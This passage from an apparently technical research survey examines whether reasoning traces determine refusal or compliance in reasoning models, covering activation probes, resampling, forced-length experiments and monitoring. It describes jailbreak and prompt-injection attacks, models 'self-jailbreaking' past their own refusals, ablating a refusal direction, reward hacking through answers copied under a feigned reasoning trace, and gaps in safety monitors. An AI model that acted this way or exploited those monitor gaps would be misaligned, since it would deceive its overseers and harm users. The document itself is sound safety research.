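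The control does not show that the probe predicts the outcome better than one could from the prompt alone. By the first thinking token, the activation already depends on every word the user wrote, so a text classifier trained on the whole prompt would be a more demanding comparison.

Further training can also weaken the signal. Ri and colleagues repeated the measurement on models that had received extra safety training. The probe's AUC fell by an average of 0.11 after training with STAR-1 and SafeKey, which use traces from outside the model, but stayed about the same after training with two methods that use the model's own traces. A developer who fine-tunes a model should measure the probe's accuracy again, even if the probe has been retrained.

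### What an early prediction can and cannot show

An AUC above 0.9 at the first thinking token is possible even if many outcomes are still undecided, so it does not establish that the outcome is fixed before the model starts thinking.

Suppose a model always refuses 30 of 100 prompts, always complies with another 30, and is equally likely to do either on the remaining 40. A probe at the first token that estimates the probability of refusal perfectly would score the three groups 1, 0 and 0.5. With one run per prompt, we would expect 50 refusals and 50 compliant responses, with 20 of each coming from the 40 uncertain prompts. The AUC is calculated over all pairs of one refusal and one compliant response. The probe ranks a pair correctly unless both responses come from uncertain prompts, in which case their scores are tied. These ties make up 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the pairs, and each counts as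 half correct, so the AUC is 0.92.

The AUC is high here even though the model is equally likely to comply or refuse on two-fifths of the prompts. To find out how often this happens, researchers have to sample several responses to the same prompt or continue the same opening of a trace several times.

### Why the signal is weak in the middle of the trace

Ri and colleagues also compared refusals with compliant runs throughout the trace. They divided each trace into 100 evenly spaced positions and computed a Fisher discriminant ratio at each one:

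J(t) = ‖μ_R(t) − μ_C(t)‖² / tr Σ_W(t)

The numerator of J is the squared distance between the average activation in runs that end in refusal and the average in runs that end in compliance. The denominator is the variance within the two groups, summed over all coordinates. J is high when the groups are far apart compared with the spread inside each group.

In all four models, J was high at the first thinking token, fell through the middle of the trace and rose again at the end. Ri and colleagues found the same pattern in five more models, including Qwen3-32B and two distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

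Differences in wording probably account for much of the drop in accuracy midway through the trace, though the paper doesn't test any explanation. At the first token, all traces are at the same stage. The model has just processed the prompt and is writing a stock opening, so most of the variation between activations comes from the prompts. Halfway through, one trace may be describing a chemical, another quoting a policy and a third numbering a list. Activations in the final layer serve mainly to choose the next token, so they vary with the wording, and this variation hides the difference between refusal and compliance. At the end, the traces are again at the same stage. The model is about to begin its response, so the activations differ depending on whether it will start with "I'm sorry" or "Here is".

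Activations can still contain information about the outcome when J is low. J uses every coordinate, but a trained probe can pick out the few that matter. Suppose only one of 4,000 coordinates differs between the groups, by two standard deviations. J would be close to zero, but a probe that read this coordinate would have an AUC of about 0.92 if the values were normally distributed. The valley is therefore better evidence that the difference becomes harder to detect than that it disappears.

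Ri and colleagues used separate probes at 20 positions in the prompt and found that the signal jumps near the end. This happens partly because each token's activation depends only on the text up to that token, so only the last few positions reflect nearly the whole request. The model must also combine what it has read into a choice of first words just before it starts writing.

### The refusal cliff

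According to the summary by Ri and colleagues, *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) tracked a refusal score in reasoning models with poor safety training. The score indicates how strongly the activations point towards refusal. Many of these models recognised harmful prompts and kept a high refusal score through most of the trace, but the score dropped sharply in the last few tokens before the response.

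The valley and Ri and colleagues' finding that the signal gets stronger at the end can both be true, because Ri and colleagues measured the gap between refusals and compliant runs, whereas Yin and colleagues measured the level of the score. If the score drops mainly in the runs that go on to comply, the gap widens. For example, between the middle of the trace and the point just before the response, the score might stay at 0.9 in runs that end in refusal and fall from 0.8 to 0.2 in runs that end in compliance. The gap would then grow from 0.1 to 0.7.

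The cliff could explain the right-hand side of the valley in this way, but not the left, because a probe at the first token would struggle to tell compliant runs from refusals if every harmful prompt produced a high refusal score at first. The difference may come from the models, since one with weak safety training could recognise harm reliably and still fail to act on it. A high score in the middle of the trace might also show that the model has recognised a harmful request more than that it is going to refuse, in which case the drop would not mean that the model had changed its decision.

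The cliff is a reason for operators to keep monitoring until the trace ends. A monitor that stopped at 90% of the trace could record a high refusal score and miss the drop.

### Early prediction on harmful prompts

Chan and colleagues had a labelled response for every sentence of a trace, so they could test how far ahead a probe can predict. Activations from the twentieth sentence still carried information about responses 50 sentences later.

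The probe works even though Ri and colleagues' valley might suggest that a position like this is among the worst places for one. One reason may be that Chan and colleagues always recorded the last token of a sentence. These tokens are mostly punctuation and come at similar points in the text, so their activations should vary less with the wording than those of tokens picked at fixed fractions of the trace. The logistic regression could also find a useful direction that J averages away.

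All the prompts were harmful, so the probe could not succeed by separating harmful prompts from harmless ones. It outperformed GPT-4.1-nano by an average of 18.9 F1 points. It also kept working when the models had up to 4,000 thinking tokens instead of 500.

Part of the early signal probably comes from the prompt. If a model almost always refuses one request and almost always answers another, a probe can predict both outcomes at any point in the trace just by distinguishing the two requests.

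### Combining many tokens

Chrabąszcz and colleagues compared probes that read the last token with probes that pool activations from all the tokens so far. They again tried to predict whether WildGuard would label responses from their seven reasoning models as harmful.

Average pooling takes the mean of the vectors. Max pooling keeps the highest value that each coordinate has reached. In their version, a small neural network φ first converts the activation h of each token into a shorter list of learned features, and the probe then computes

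u_t = max φ(h_i) over all tokens i up to t

s_t = w·u_t + b

Because some weights are negative, the score s_t can fall as the trace grows, even though the features in u_t cannot. Suppose one feature responds to harmful content, with a weight of 2, and another responds to refusal, with a weight of −3. After a harmful prompt, the features might be 1.0 and 0.1, which gives a score of 1.7. If the model then writes several sentences about declining, the second feature might rise to 0.9, which lowers the score to −0.7.

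Chrabąszcz and colleagues computed such scores at 12 to 14 layers and trained a final step to combine them. Their probes have 46 to 86 million trained parameters, compared with 101 in the probe of Ri and colleagues. Most of this size is unnecessary, since replacing the small network with a single linear step lowered AUC by only about 0.01 on the three models they tried.

They also compared four kinds of training data. The results here are averages over the seven models. A template is fixed wording used to present an existing conversation and ask whether it is harmful.

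| Training data | Last token | Average pooling | Max pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing conversations in a template | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Existing responses in a template, without the prompt | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Existing conversations, no template | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| The model's own prompts and traces | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| All four | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

Pooling outperformed the last-token probe in all 28 combinations of model and training data. The last-token probe was also unstable. Its predicted probability changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, so an operator could get opposite predictions from adjacent tokens.

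However, the overall gap of 20 points makes the last token look worse for detection than it is. In three of the four rows, the training data contained no reasoning traces from the model. A last-token probe trained on templates learns from the token at the end of a fixed phrase, but is then tested at the end of a trace, where the text is quite different. When the probe was trained on the model's own traces, the last-token AUC rose to 0.86 and the gap to max pooling halved to about 10 points.

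The probes also use different classifiers, with a simple statistical model of each class for the last-token and average-pooling probes and a neural network for the max-pooling probe. The fairest comparison is therefore between the last-token and average-pooling probes, and average pooling still does much better. A table of single-layer probes in the paper's appendix is harder to reconcile with this advantage. Pooled and unpooled probes that used both prompt and response differed by less than 0.02 at every layer from 8 to 30, but the table doesn't show which tokens the unpooled probes used.

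The first version of the paper wrongly reported that average pooling scored near chance. Chrabąszcz and colleagues later found that they had stored the scores in a number format that was too coarse. The scores for the two classes were in the thousands and usually differed by about 1, but neighbouring values in that format were 8 to 16 apart, so rounding erased the difference.

### Moving a probe to new data

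Jailbreak prompts change constantly, so a useful probe has to work on prompts unlike those it was trained on. Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested the max-pooling probes trained on WildGuardMix templates on another safety dataset, Aegis. They then tried to improve the predictions without changing the probes, by using how the probe's score changed over time.

The researchers recorded the probability after every token and calculated 55 features of the resulting curve, including its average, its slope, its largest drop, the jump where the prompt ends and the trace begins, and the final value as a fraction of the peak. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, used these features to predict whether the response was harmful.

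| Model | Probe on WildGuardMix | Probe on Aegis | Path features on Aegis, trained on WildGuardMix | Path features on Aegis, trained on Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.86 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
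| Gemma-4-31B | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

Every probe got worse on Aegis, and the two Gemma probes fell below chance. An AUC of 0.307 for Gemma-4-12B means harmless responses usually scored higher than harmful ones. Reversing the scores would give 0.693, but an operator would need labelled examples from the new data to know to do this.

Max pooling may have contributed to the Gemma failures. On WildGuardMix, average pooling scored 0.95 and 0.90 for these two models, compared with 0.86 and 0.82 for max pooling. Average pooling might also have transferred better, but Chrabąszcz and colleagues used only max pooling in the transfer tests.

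Path features recovered much of the loss, even when the random forest had seen no Aegis data. The curve's final value and the ratio of that value to the peak were among the most useful features for detecting harm. The ratio could help when the probe's general level is unreliable, because a curve that rises during the prompt and then falls back suggests a refusal whether it peaked at 0.9 or 0.4.

Across 112 combinations of model, training dataset and test dataset, the benefit of path features depended on how well the original probe worked. Where the probe's AUC was below 0.70, path features raised it in all 34 cases, by an average of 0.22. Between 0.70 and 0.80, they added 0.07. Above 0.80, the average gain was zero, and in 14 of 49 cases the path features were significantly worse. They are mainly useful when the original probe might fail on new data, and can slightly reduce performance when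 it doesn't.

The path features need fairly little data. With 1,700 example curves from WildGuardMix, compared with about 86,000 in the full set, they already reached 0.74 and 0.76 on the two Gemma models. Twenty-two standard features from a public library worked about as well as the 55 designed for the paper, which suggests that the gain does not depend on a lucky choice of features.

The results on Aegis also suggest that the first-token probes' AUCs of 0.90 to 0.97 could fall considerably on a new family of jailbreak prompts. Ri and colleagues tested these probes on new prompts from familiar datasets, where the max-pooling probes also scored well.

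### Harmful responses after safe-looking traces

Probes would be especially valuable when the trace seems safe but the response is harmful, since a text monitor has little evidence of harm to detect. Chrabąszcz and colleagues collected 508 such cases from four models and two datasets. They set the threshold so that 5% of safe responses triggered an alarm.

At that threshold, the max-pooling probe caught 38.4% of these cases and the path features caught 42.1%. The difference is not statistically significant. The path features were ahead in six of the eight combinations of model and dataset, but each combination has fewer than 100 cases.

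Random alarms would catch only 5% of the cases, so catching about 40% suggests that the activations contain information that WildGuard didn't find in the text. Most cases still go undetected. The detection rate for serious harm could be higher or lower, because some of the 508 cases are mild or mislabelled, like the prank-call suggestion described earlier. Chrabąszcz and colleagues set the threshold using safe responses from the test data. An operator would have to set it in advance, and the false-alarm rate could then differ from 5%.

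### Why the studies point to different positions

Ri and colleagues found the strongest signal at the start and end of the trace, while Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that the last token was the worst choice. Chan and colleagues got useful predictions from the middle. The studies measured different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

| Study | Tokens used | Layers | Outcome predicted | Prompts |
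|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ri and colleagues | One token at a fixed position | Final | Refusal or compliance | Harmful and benign |
| Chan and colleagues | Last token of a sentence | Not compared here | Safe or harmful response | Harmful |
| Chrabąszcz and colleagues | One token, or all tokens pooled | 12 to 14 combined | Safe or harmful response | Harmful and benign |

Ri and colleagues based their finding about the end of the trace on J, which they recomputed at each position. Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained most of their last-token probes on other kinds of text. Such a probe can fail at a position even if the activations there clearly separate the outcomes.

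The choice of layer may also matter. Chrabąszcz and colleagues report in their appendix that single-layer probes with pooling reached an AUC of 0.95 at layer 13 and 0.91 at layer 31, the last layer. The final layer is closely tied to the next word, so a study using only this layer might find a deeper valley than one using middle layers. Ri and colleagues report results only for the final layer, so this is a guess.

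The two studies also define the outcome differently. When a model answers a harmless question, Ri and colleagues count the response as compliance, while Chrabąszcz and colleagues count it as safe. Chrabąszcz and colleagues also count refusals as safe, so a harmless answer and a refusal can fall into opposite classes in the first study but the same class in the second.

In all the studies, much of the information is available early in the trace. The path features of Chrabąszcz and colleagues had an average AUC of 0.906 across the seven models with only the first 5% of the trace, compared with 0.944 with the complete trace. Using the complete trace reduces the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 9.4% to 5.6%, a drop of about 40%. Most of this improvement comes within the first 500 tokens, but the median trace in this test was only 592 tokens long.

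An operator who wants to stop a response early could predict the outcome with a probe at the first thinking token, then update the prediction using pooled activations as the trace grows.

### Compliance or just a harmful prompt?

Like any detector, a probe can get a high AUC on a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts just by recognising the harmful ones. This risk is greatest when the probe is meant to predict harmful responses, because almost all of those follow harmful prompts.

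Suppose half of the prompts are harmful, and 10% of responses are harmful, all of them to harmful prompts. Out of every 100 responses, 90 are then safe, 40 of them to harmful prompts and 50 to harmless ones. A perfect detector of harmful prompts would score the 10 harmful responses above the 50 safe responses to harmless prompts and the same as the other 40. Its AUC for predicting harmful responses would be 0.78, even though it does not measure compliance.

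The template-trained probes of Chrabąszcz and colleagues are open to this objection, since they were trained to recognise harmful conversations, without data on whether the model under test complied. Their average AUC was still 0.92. In the invented example, a probe with an overall AUC of 0.92 would need an AUC of at least 0.82 on the harmful prompts alone. Probes trained on the model's own traces, which scored 0.96, would need at least 0.91. If the real mix of prompts is similar, these probes detect more than whether a prompt is harmful. AUCs for harmful prompts alone would settle the question, but Chrabąszcz and colleagues don't report them.

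The data of Ri and colleagues are less vulnerable to this problem, because many of their harmful prompts are disguised and their benign prompts look dangerous. We can use the refusal rates in the first table to estimate how well a perfect detector of harmful prompts would predict refusal. Its AUC would be 0.55 to 0.61, depending on the model, if the models refused the additional benign prompts as often as the original ones. The first-token probes scored 0.90 to 0.97, so recognising which prompts are truly harmful cannot explain their success.

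Scores for harmful and benign prompts separately are a more direct test, because a detector that only recognised harmful prompts would get an AUC of 0.5. If the range of 0.840 to 0.948 does describe the two types separately, the probes score well above that. A probe could still gain a little from recognising which dataset a prompt came from. GPT-OSS-20B complied with 23.0% of the WildJailbreak prompts and 44.9% of the FORTRESS prompts, so telling the two datasets apart would give an AUC of about 0.59 on harmful prompts.

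These comparisons rule out the simplest version of the objection, but a probe might still be detecting the model's estimate of how dangerous a prompt is. If the model refuses every prompt it rates as dangerous, such a probe would predict refusal very well, even on harmless prompts. That is good enough for an operator who wants to know which prompts will get through, but it would not help with a prompt that the model refuses on some runs and answers on others.

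Testing that ability requires several runs of the same prompt. For each prompt, the test compares the probe's scores for the runs that complied with its scores for the runs that refused. A probe that reads only the prompt would get an AUC of 0.5 in this comparison, so any higher AUC would have to come from the trace. Ri and colleagues generated one response per prompt for their probes, so their results cannot show how much the trace adds.

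## Experiments that cut, resample or switch off the trace

A feature of the trace can predict the outcome without causing it. If heavily disguised jailbreak prompts lead to both longer traces and more compliance, trace length will predict compliance, but making the model write another 500 tokens might change nothing. Extra reasoning could also push a model towards compliance on some prompts and towards refusal on others, so that trace length had an AUC near 0.5 even though the reasoning affected every response.

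To learn what the trace does, researchers have to alter it and see whether the response changes. They can resample the response after a fixed trace, cut the trace short, switch thinking off or force it to continue. A model stops thinking when the end-of-thinking marker becomes a likely next token. Blocking that marker makes the model write text it would rarely have written, on a prompt that may never produce a long trace by itself. Failure-First's AUC of 0.503 measures whether naturally long traces go with compliance, and the effect of forcing a longer trace is therefore poor evidence about that.

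### Fixing the trace and resampling the response

Yamaguchi and colleagues took 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts from five benchmarks. For this test they added 500 more borderline prompts, because some models, especially GPT-OSS-20B, refused so many of the original ones. Each of four models wrote five traces per prompt and five responses after each trace. The StrongREJECT evaluator scored every response from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

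The table compares the average standard deviation of scores among responses that follow the same trace with that among responses that follow different traces. If only the prompt mattered, the two would be equal.

| Model | Mean score | Spread with the prompt fixed | Spread with prompt and trace fixed | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 | 49% |
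| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 | 38% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 | 93% |

Some of the reduction comes from sample size, because small samples tend to understate the spread, and the first standard deviation uses up to 25 responses while the second uses only five. Suppose a model complies with a prompt 10% of the time whatever its trace contains, and every score is 0 or 1. The expected standard deviation is then 0.28 for 25 responses and 0.17 for five. That is a drop of 38%, the same as for Qwen3-8B. When every score is 0 or 1, sample size alone could produce a drop of at most 59%, which is too small to explain the result for GPT-OSS-20B. The averages for the other three models are less conclusive.

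Results for individual prompts are stronger evidence. Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for prompts whose scores had a standard deviation of at least 0.43 overall but at most 0.03 on average once the trace was fixed. With five traces and scores of 0 or 1, a prompt passes only if all five responses after each trace agree and at least two traces lead to each outcome. If the trace had no effect, fewer than one prompt in a million would pass, but at least 32 passed for each model.

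So on those prompts, the outcome depends on which trace the model happens to write. But by the end of a trace, the model has often written what its response will be, so holding the whole trace fixed cannot show which part made the difference.

### The opening sentence

To find that part, Yamaguchi and colleagues kept the first sentence of a trace, then the first two, and so on. From each prefix, the model wrote the rest of the trace and a response ten times. They tested two models, each on 32 prompts that had passed the filter. The results therefore describe prompts on which the trace matters most, and it would probably matter much less on a random prompt.

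The spread in outcomes fell sharply near the start of the trace for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, often after a single sentence, but gradually for GPT-OSS-20B. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation may teach a model to imitate the form of deliberation without its function, but the two models also differ in size, so the cause is uncertain.

They then tested opening sentences separately, with 15 continuations of each. On a prompt about identity theft, the average score was 0.00 for traces that began "Okay, so someone is asking me how to commit identity theft" and 0.98 for traces that began "Okay, so I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft". Both sentences go on to mention stolen credit cards. The paper prints 28 openings for six prompts, and we can sort them by how they present the request.

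| The opening sentence presents the request as | Openings | Mean score (range), R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Mean score (range), R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something that a person is asking | 9 | 0.01 (0 to 0.07) | 0.05 (0 to 0.15) |
| A matter of helping or answering someone | 5 | 0.16 (0 to 0.39) | 0.33 (0 to 0.64) |
| The model's own task | 14 | 0.75 (0.18 to 0.99) | 0.88 (0.51 to 1.00) |

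All the openings came from the Llama model's traces, but they had similar effects on the Qwen model, which DeepSeek distilled from the same teacher. The pattern has exceptions. For example, one opening for the identity theft prompt took up the task as the model's own and began working out how to educate someone about the crime, yet the Llama model usually went on to refuse.

The sentences also differ in ways other than framing. One opening that led to refusal describes the question as "really concerning", and one that led to compliance omits the word "insulting" from a request for insulting comments. A cleaner test would change only the words that indicate whose task it is. The pattern also may not hold for other models. In a Qwen3-8B example from the same paper, the trace states that the user wants a fake news story, but the response complies fully.

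Changing the opening of a trace can also affect a much broader set of prompts. Ri and colleagues tested SafePath, a defence that starts every trace with "Let's think about safety first," on their full set of harmful and benign prompts.

| Model | Complied with harmful prompts, before and after | Refused benign prompts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% → 68.2% | 6.0% → 13.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% → 30.7% | 21.2% → 49.1% |
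| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% → 31.9% | 38.5% → 71.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% → 22.5% | 44.9% → 48.8% |

Starting the trace with a five-word sentence cut Olmo's compliance with harmful prompts by 40 percentage points, so the start of the trace clearly affects the outcome. The sentence also made every model refuse more benign prompts. It seems to make refusal more likely in general, without making the models much better at telling harmful prompts from benign ones.

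### Responses from a partial trace

Ri and colleagues measured how soon the outcome becomes stable. They sampled eight traces for each prompt and cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. The model then wrote eight responses from every cut. If q is the share of refusals among the eight responses from one cut, then

continuation variance = average of 4q(1 − q) over the traces

The factor of 4 makes the maximum 1, which an even split reaches. A cut followed by eight refusals scores 0, and one followed by seven refusals and one compliant response scores 4 × 0.875 × 0.125 = 0.44. If six of a prompt's eight traces have unanimous responses, one has a 7–1 split and one has an even split, the continuation variance for that prompt is (0.44 + 1) / 8 = 0.18. If every response were a coin flip, the expected value would be 0.875 rather than 1, because eight flips often split unevenly.

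Continuation variance was below 0.2 in all four models when only the first 20% of the trace was fixed, and it fell further as more was fixed. Ri and colleagues conclude that the first part of the trace sets a course that later thinking rarely changes.

The measure supports a narrower conclusion because it only compares responses from the same cut. In the worked example, three of the unanimous traces could lead to refusal and three to compliance, and the choice of trace would then matter a great deal. A trace's outcome could also change between cuts, from all refusals at 20% to all compliant responses at 100%, and the variance would still be zero at both points.

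The second possibility is a concern because the paper's description suggests that the model answered directly from each cut, without writing the rest of the trace. Yamaguchi and colleagues had the model regenerate the rest, which is a better test of whether later reasoning changes the outcome. In GPT-OSS-20B, later reasoning often did change it, though only on the prompts they selected. Complete reversals are probably uncommon on ordinary prompts, since even removing the whole trace changes the usual outcome for only a minority of them.

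### Swings in stance

Reasoning traces sometimes alternate between reasons to help and reasons to refuse. Ri and colleagues tested whether this alternation affects the response. They sampled four traces for each of 500 prompts, half of them harmful, and had three language models label every sentence as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance or neutral. The models' labels agreed fairly well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64.

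For each swing, they cut the trace just before and just after the change and sampled 100 responses from each cut. The effect of the swing is

effect = s · (refusal rate after − refusal rate before)

where s is 1 for a swing towards refusal and −1 for a swing towards compliance. If the refusal rate rises from 40% to 75% across a swing towards refusal, the effect is 0.35. A negative effect would mean that the responses moved against the text.

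Only 15% to 34% of traces contained a swing, depending on the model, and 71% to 92% of the swings had no statistically significant effect. About three-quarters occurred when at least 95% of the responses already had the same outcome.

| Model | Swings per trace | Significant swings per trace | Share that were significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.20 | 0.10 | 8% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1.43 | 0.19 | 13% |
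| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.66 | 0.14 | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.32 | 0.09 | 28% |

GPT-OSS-20B had the fewest swings, but they were the most likely to matter. This fits the gradual change that Yamaguchi and colleagues saw in its traces.

Some of the other swings may have had effects too small to detect. With 100 responses from each cut, a refusal rate that starts at 50% must change by about 14 percentage points to be significant. Still, a monitor that treated every swing towards refusal as a sign that refusal had become more likely would usually be relying on text that had little effect. When a swing had a significant effect, the responses moved in the direction of the text in 87% to 98% of cases. Such text can be a useful signal, but mainly while the model could still either refuse or comply.

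### Thinking on and off

The simplest experiment removes the trace. Ri and colleagues sampled 32 responses per prompt with thinking on and 32 with thinking off, and labelled each prompt by its more common outcome in each setting. Between 70% and 97% of prompts had the same label in both, depending on the model and the type of prompt.

Thinking didn't make any of the four models better on both harmful and benign prompts. Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more with thinking on, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more. Majority labels are coarse, since a prompt whose refusal rate falls from 95% to 55% keeps its label. Ri and colleagues also counted every shift in the refusal rate and reached largely the same conclusion about the trade-off.

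*When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on three Qwen3 models with 2,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak. The classifier Llama Guard 3 labelled the responses as harmful or not harmful.

| Model | Harmful answers, thinking off | Harmful answers, thinking on | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 35.4% | 41.4% | +6.0 |
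| Qwen3-14B | 32.3% | 35.6% | +3.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 30.9% | 41.5% | +10.6 |

A difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so even the smallest change is probably real. The changes don't grow steadily with model size. They are also net figures, so a rise of six points could mean that 6% of prompts switched to harmful answers, or that 20% did and 14% switched the other way.

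The 41.4% for Qwen3-8B is about half the compliance rate that Ri and colleagues measured for the same model on WildJailbreak. Most of the gap is probably due to different labelling. Ri and colleagues counted responses that did not refuse, whereas Llama Guard detects harmful content, and a model can comply with a jailbreak prompt without writing anything that the classifier flags.

Mao and colleagues suggest that thinking adds harm through "self-jailbreak", in which the model first recognises that a request is harmful and then gives reasons not to refuse. They attribute nearly 80% of the unsafe responses they analysed to this pattern, and 93.7% of those from DeepSeek-R1. In more than half of these cases, the model treated a warning as enough to make a harmful answer acceptable.

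These percentages describe what the traces contain but don't show that the reasoning caused the harm. Qwen3-32B gave harmful answers to 30.9% of the prompts even when it produced no trace, so many of the failures with thinking on would probably have happened anyway. Resampling the trace from the sentence where the model recognises the harm would be a more direct test of causation.

Switching thinking off can do more than remove the trace. Qwen3's developers trained it to answer both with and without a trace, so the switch also selects a different learned way of answering. Comparing the two modes therefore helps an operator choose between them, but measures less precisely what the trace itself contributes.

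### Forced length and extra computation

Ri and colleagues also varied the length of the trace, cutting some traces to a fraction of their natural length and extending others by blocking the end-of-thinking marker. In most of the models, compliance with both harmful and benign prompts tended to rise with the length of the trace up to its natural end. Forcing the model past that point made little further difference. GPT-OSS-20B was again the exception, refusing more prompts of both kinds as it thought longer.

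Researchers who ran a pilot test on the open model s1-32B reportedly saw compliance rise from 27% to 80% as they lengthened its reasoning.

An earlier OpenAI paper, *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), suggested the opposite. The researchers gave o1-preview and o1-mini more computation for reasoning and measured how often attacks succeeded. They added no training against the attacks and told the models nothing about them. Across many attacks, the success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer.

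Most of these attacks were not jailbreaks in the sense used here. In one set of tasks, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem despite hidden text meant to make it answer 42. In another, it had to look up a fact on a web page that contained planted instructions to output the word "COMPROMISED". Each task has a clear rule and an answer anyone can check, so extra reasoning gives the model more chances to detect that it is about to break the rule.

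The results were mixed on tasks closer to jailbreak compliance. For harmful requests from StrongREJECT, Zaremba and colleagues used another language model to rewrite the prompt repeatedly until an attack worked. More reasoning by the target did not reliably lower the success rate. The attacker model often found a wording that the target could answer without clearly violating policy. Longer reasoning can help a model apply a rule, but it can't settle a case that the rule leaves unclear, and even human graders often disagreed about whether such answers were harmful.

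A later paper, *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu and Xiang, 2025), found that smaller open models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 can also become more robust when forced to reason for longer, but only while the trace stays hidden from the attacker. When the attacker can read the trace, more reasoning consistently makes the models less robust, probably because each extra sentence is another chance to write something harmful or secret. This report's definition of compliance counts only the final response, so a model could become less robust in this sense without complying more often.

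*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra computation helps most when the attack resembles the model's training data. In its experiments, extra reasoning improved robustness more in models that were already robust. This could explain why GPT-OSS-20B behaves differently from the other models Ri and colleagues tested. OpenAI trained it to reason about safety policies in its trace, so longer thinking gives it more opportunity to apply them. A model without this training may use the extra reasoning to plan an answer instead. This explanation is a guess, since the comparison included only one model trained this way.

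The effect of longer reasoning thus depends on the model's training and on how clear the rule is. These experiments don't support a general threshold on trace length, even for operators who control the length. An attacker may also control it, since Zaremba and colleagues describe an attack that shortens a model's reasoning.

### How the outcome can be readable early and still depend on the trace

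Ri and colleagues could often predict refusal from the first thinking token, before the model had written any reasoning. Yamaguchi and colleagues found prompts on which the trace determines the outcome. Both findings can be true if most prompts lead to the same outcome every time and the trace matters for the rest.

The standard deviations in the first table give a rough idea of how many prompts have uncertain outcomes. Suppose each prompt either has a settled outcome or is a coin flip between 0 and 1. A coin flip has a standard deviation of 0.5, so GPT-OSS-20B's average of 0.045 would mean that 9% of prompts are coin flips. The same calculation gives 21% for Qwen3-8B and 42% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Real prompts fall between these extremes, so more of them are uncertain, but each is less uncertain than a coin flip.

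A first-token probe could have an AUC above 0.9 even with about 40% of prompts undecided, as the earlier worked example showed. The trace could therefore still matter on a substantial minority of prompts, even when the probe succeeds.

The claim by Ri and colleagues that the trace largely serves as after-the-fact justification is harder to defend in general. It fits prompts on which the model gives the same response with or without thinking, but not the prompts Yamaguchi and colleagues selected, or the large effect of a five-word opening on Olmo. "Early" can also mean either at the first token or after 20% of the trace, by which time the model has written an opening sentence that the first-token probe could not use.

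Activations raise the same question about cause. A direction in the activations might predict refusal without helping to produce it. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested this by subtracting the average activation in compliant cases from the average in refusals, which gives a "refusal direction". If r is that direction, scaled to length 1, they replaced every activation x with

x′ = x − (r · x) r

which removes the part of x that lies along r. Compliance with harmful prompts rose in all four reasoning models, so the direction does play a part in refusal. The method worked less reliably than it does on chat models without a trace, and scores on ordinary reasoning tests typically fell by 5% to 30%. In these models, refusal seems to depend on more than one direction, and some of what the edit removed also served other purposes.

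### A truncation measure from reward hacking

Cutting a trace can also show how much of it a model needed. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to detect reward hacking, in which a model in training gets a high reward through a loophole without doing the intended task. For example, the correct answer to a maths problem might appear in the prompt, disguised as the problem's ID number. A model can copy the number and still write a trace that appears to solve the problem.

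Wang and colleagues' method, TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation), is unrelated to the TRACE benchmark for safety classifiers. It cuts the trace at several points and forces the model to answer immediately. On maths problems, they sampled five answers from each cut and plotted the share that earned the reward against the percentage of the trace the model was allowed to use.

The "AUC" in the name is the area under that curve, so 0.5 does not mean chance as it would for a ROC curve. If the trace is cut at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its length, a model that copies the answer might earn the reward in 80% of attempts at the first cut and in all attempts at later cuts, for an area of 0.98. A model that solves the problem might earn it in 0%, 0%, 20%, 40% and 100% of attempts, for an area of 0.28. A large area means the model could have earned the reward with little of the reasoning it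 wrote.

Wang and colleagues flag a response if its area under the curve is larger than the average for the same model before training, when they assume it had not yet learned to exploit loopholes. In one maths test, TRACE reached an F1 near 1.0, compared with about 0.7 for a language model that read the traces. On code, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the language model scored below 0.1. Trace length did not help detect cheating, because it changed in much the same way during training whether or not the model was learning to cheat. The ICLR 2026 version of *Is it Thinking or Cheating?* describes the measure in the same terms, with the share of answers that pass a verifier on the vertical axis.

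The method could be applied to jailbreak prompts by recording the share of forced responses that comply at each cut, but the area under that curve would predict the outcome poorly. Suppose one trace has compliance rates of 0%, 0%, 20%, 80% and 100% at the five cuts, and another has 100%, 80%, 20%, 0% and 0%. The first ends in compliance and the second in refusal, but both areas are 0.38. The main reward-hacking test avoids this problem because Wang and colleagues included only responses that had earned the reward, so all the curves end high and the area measures how early they rise.

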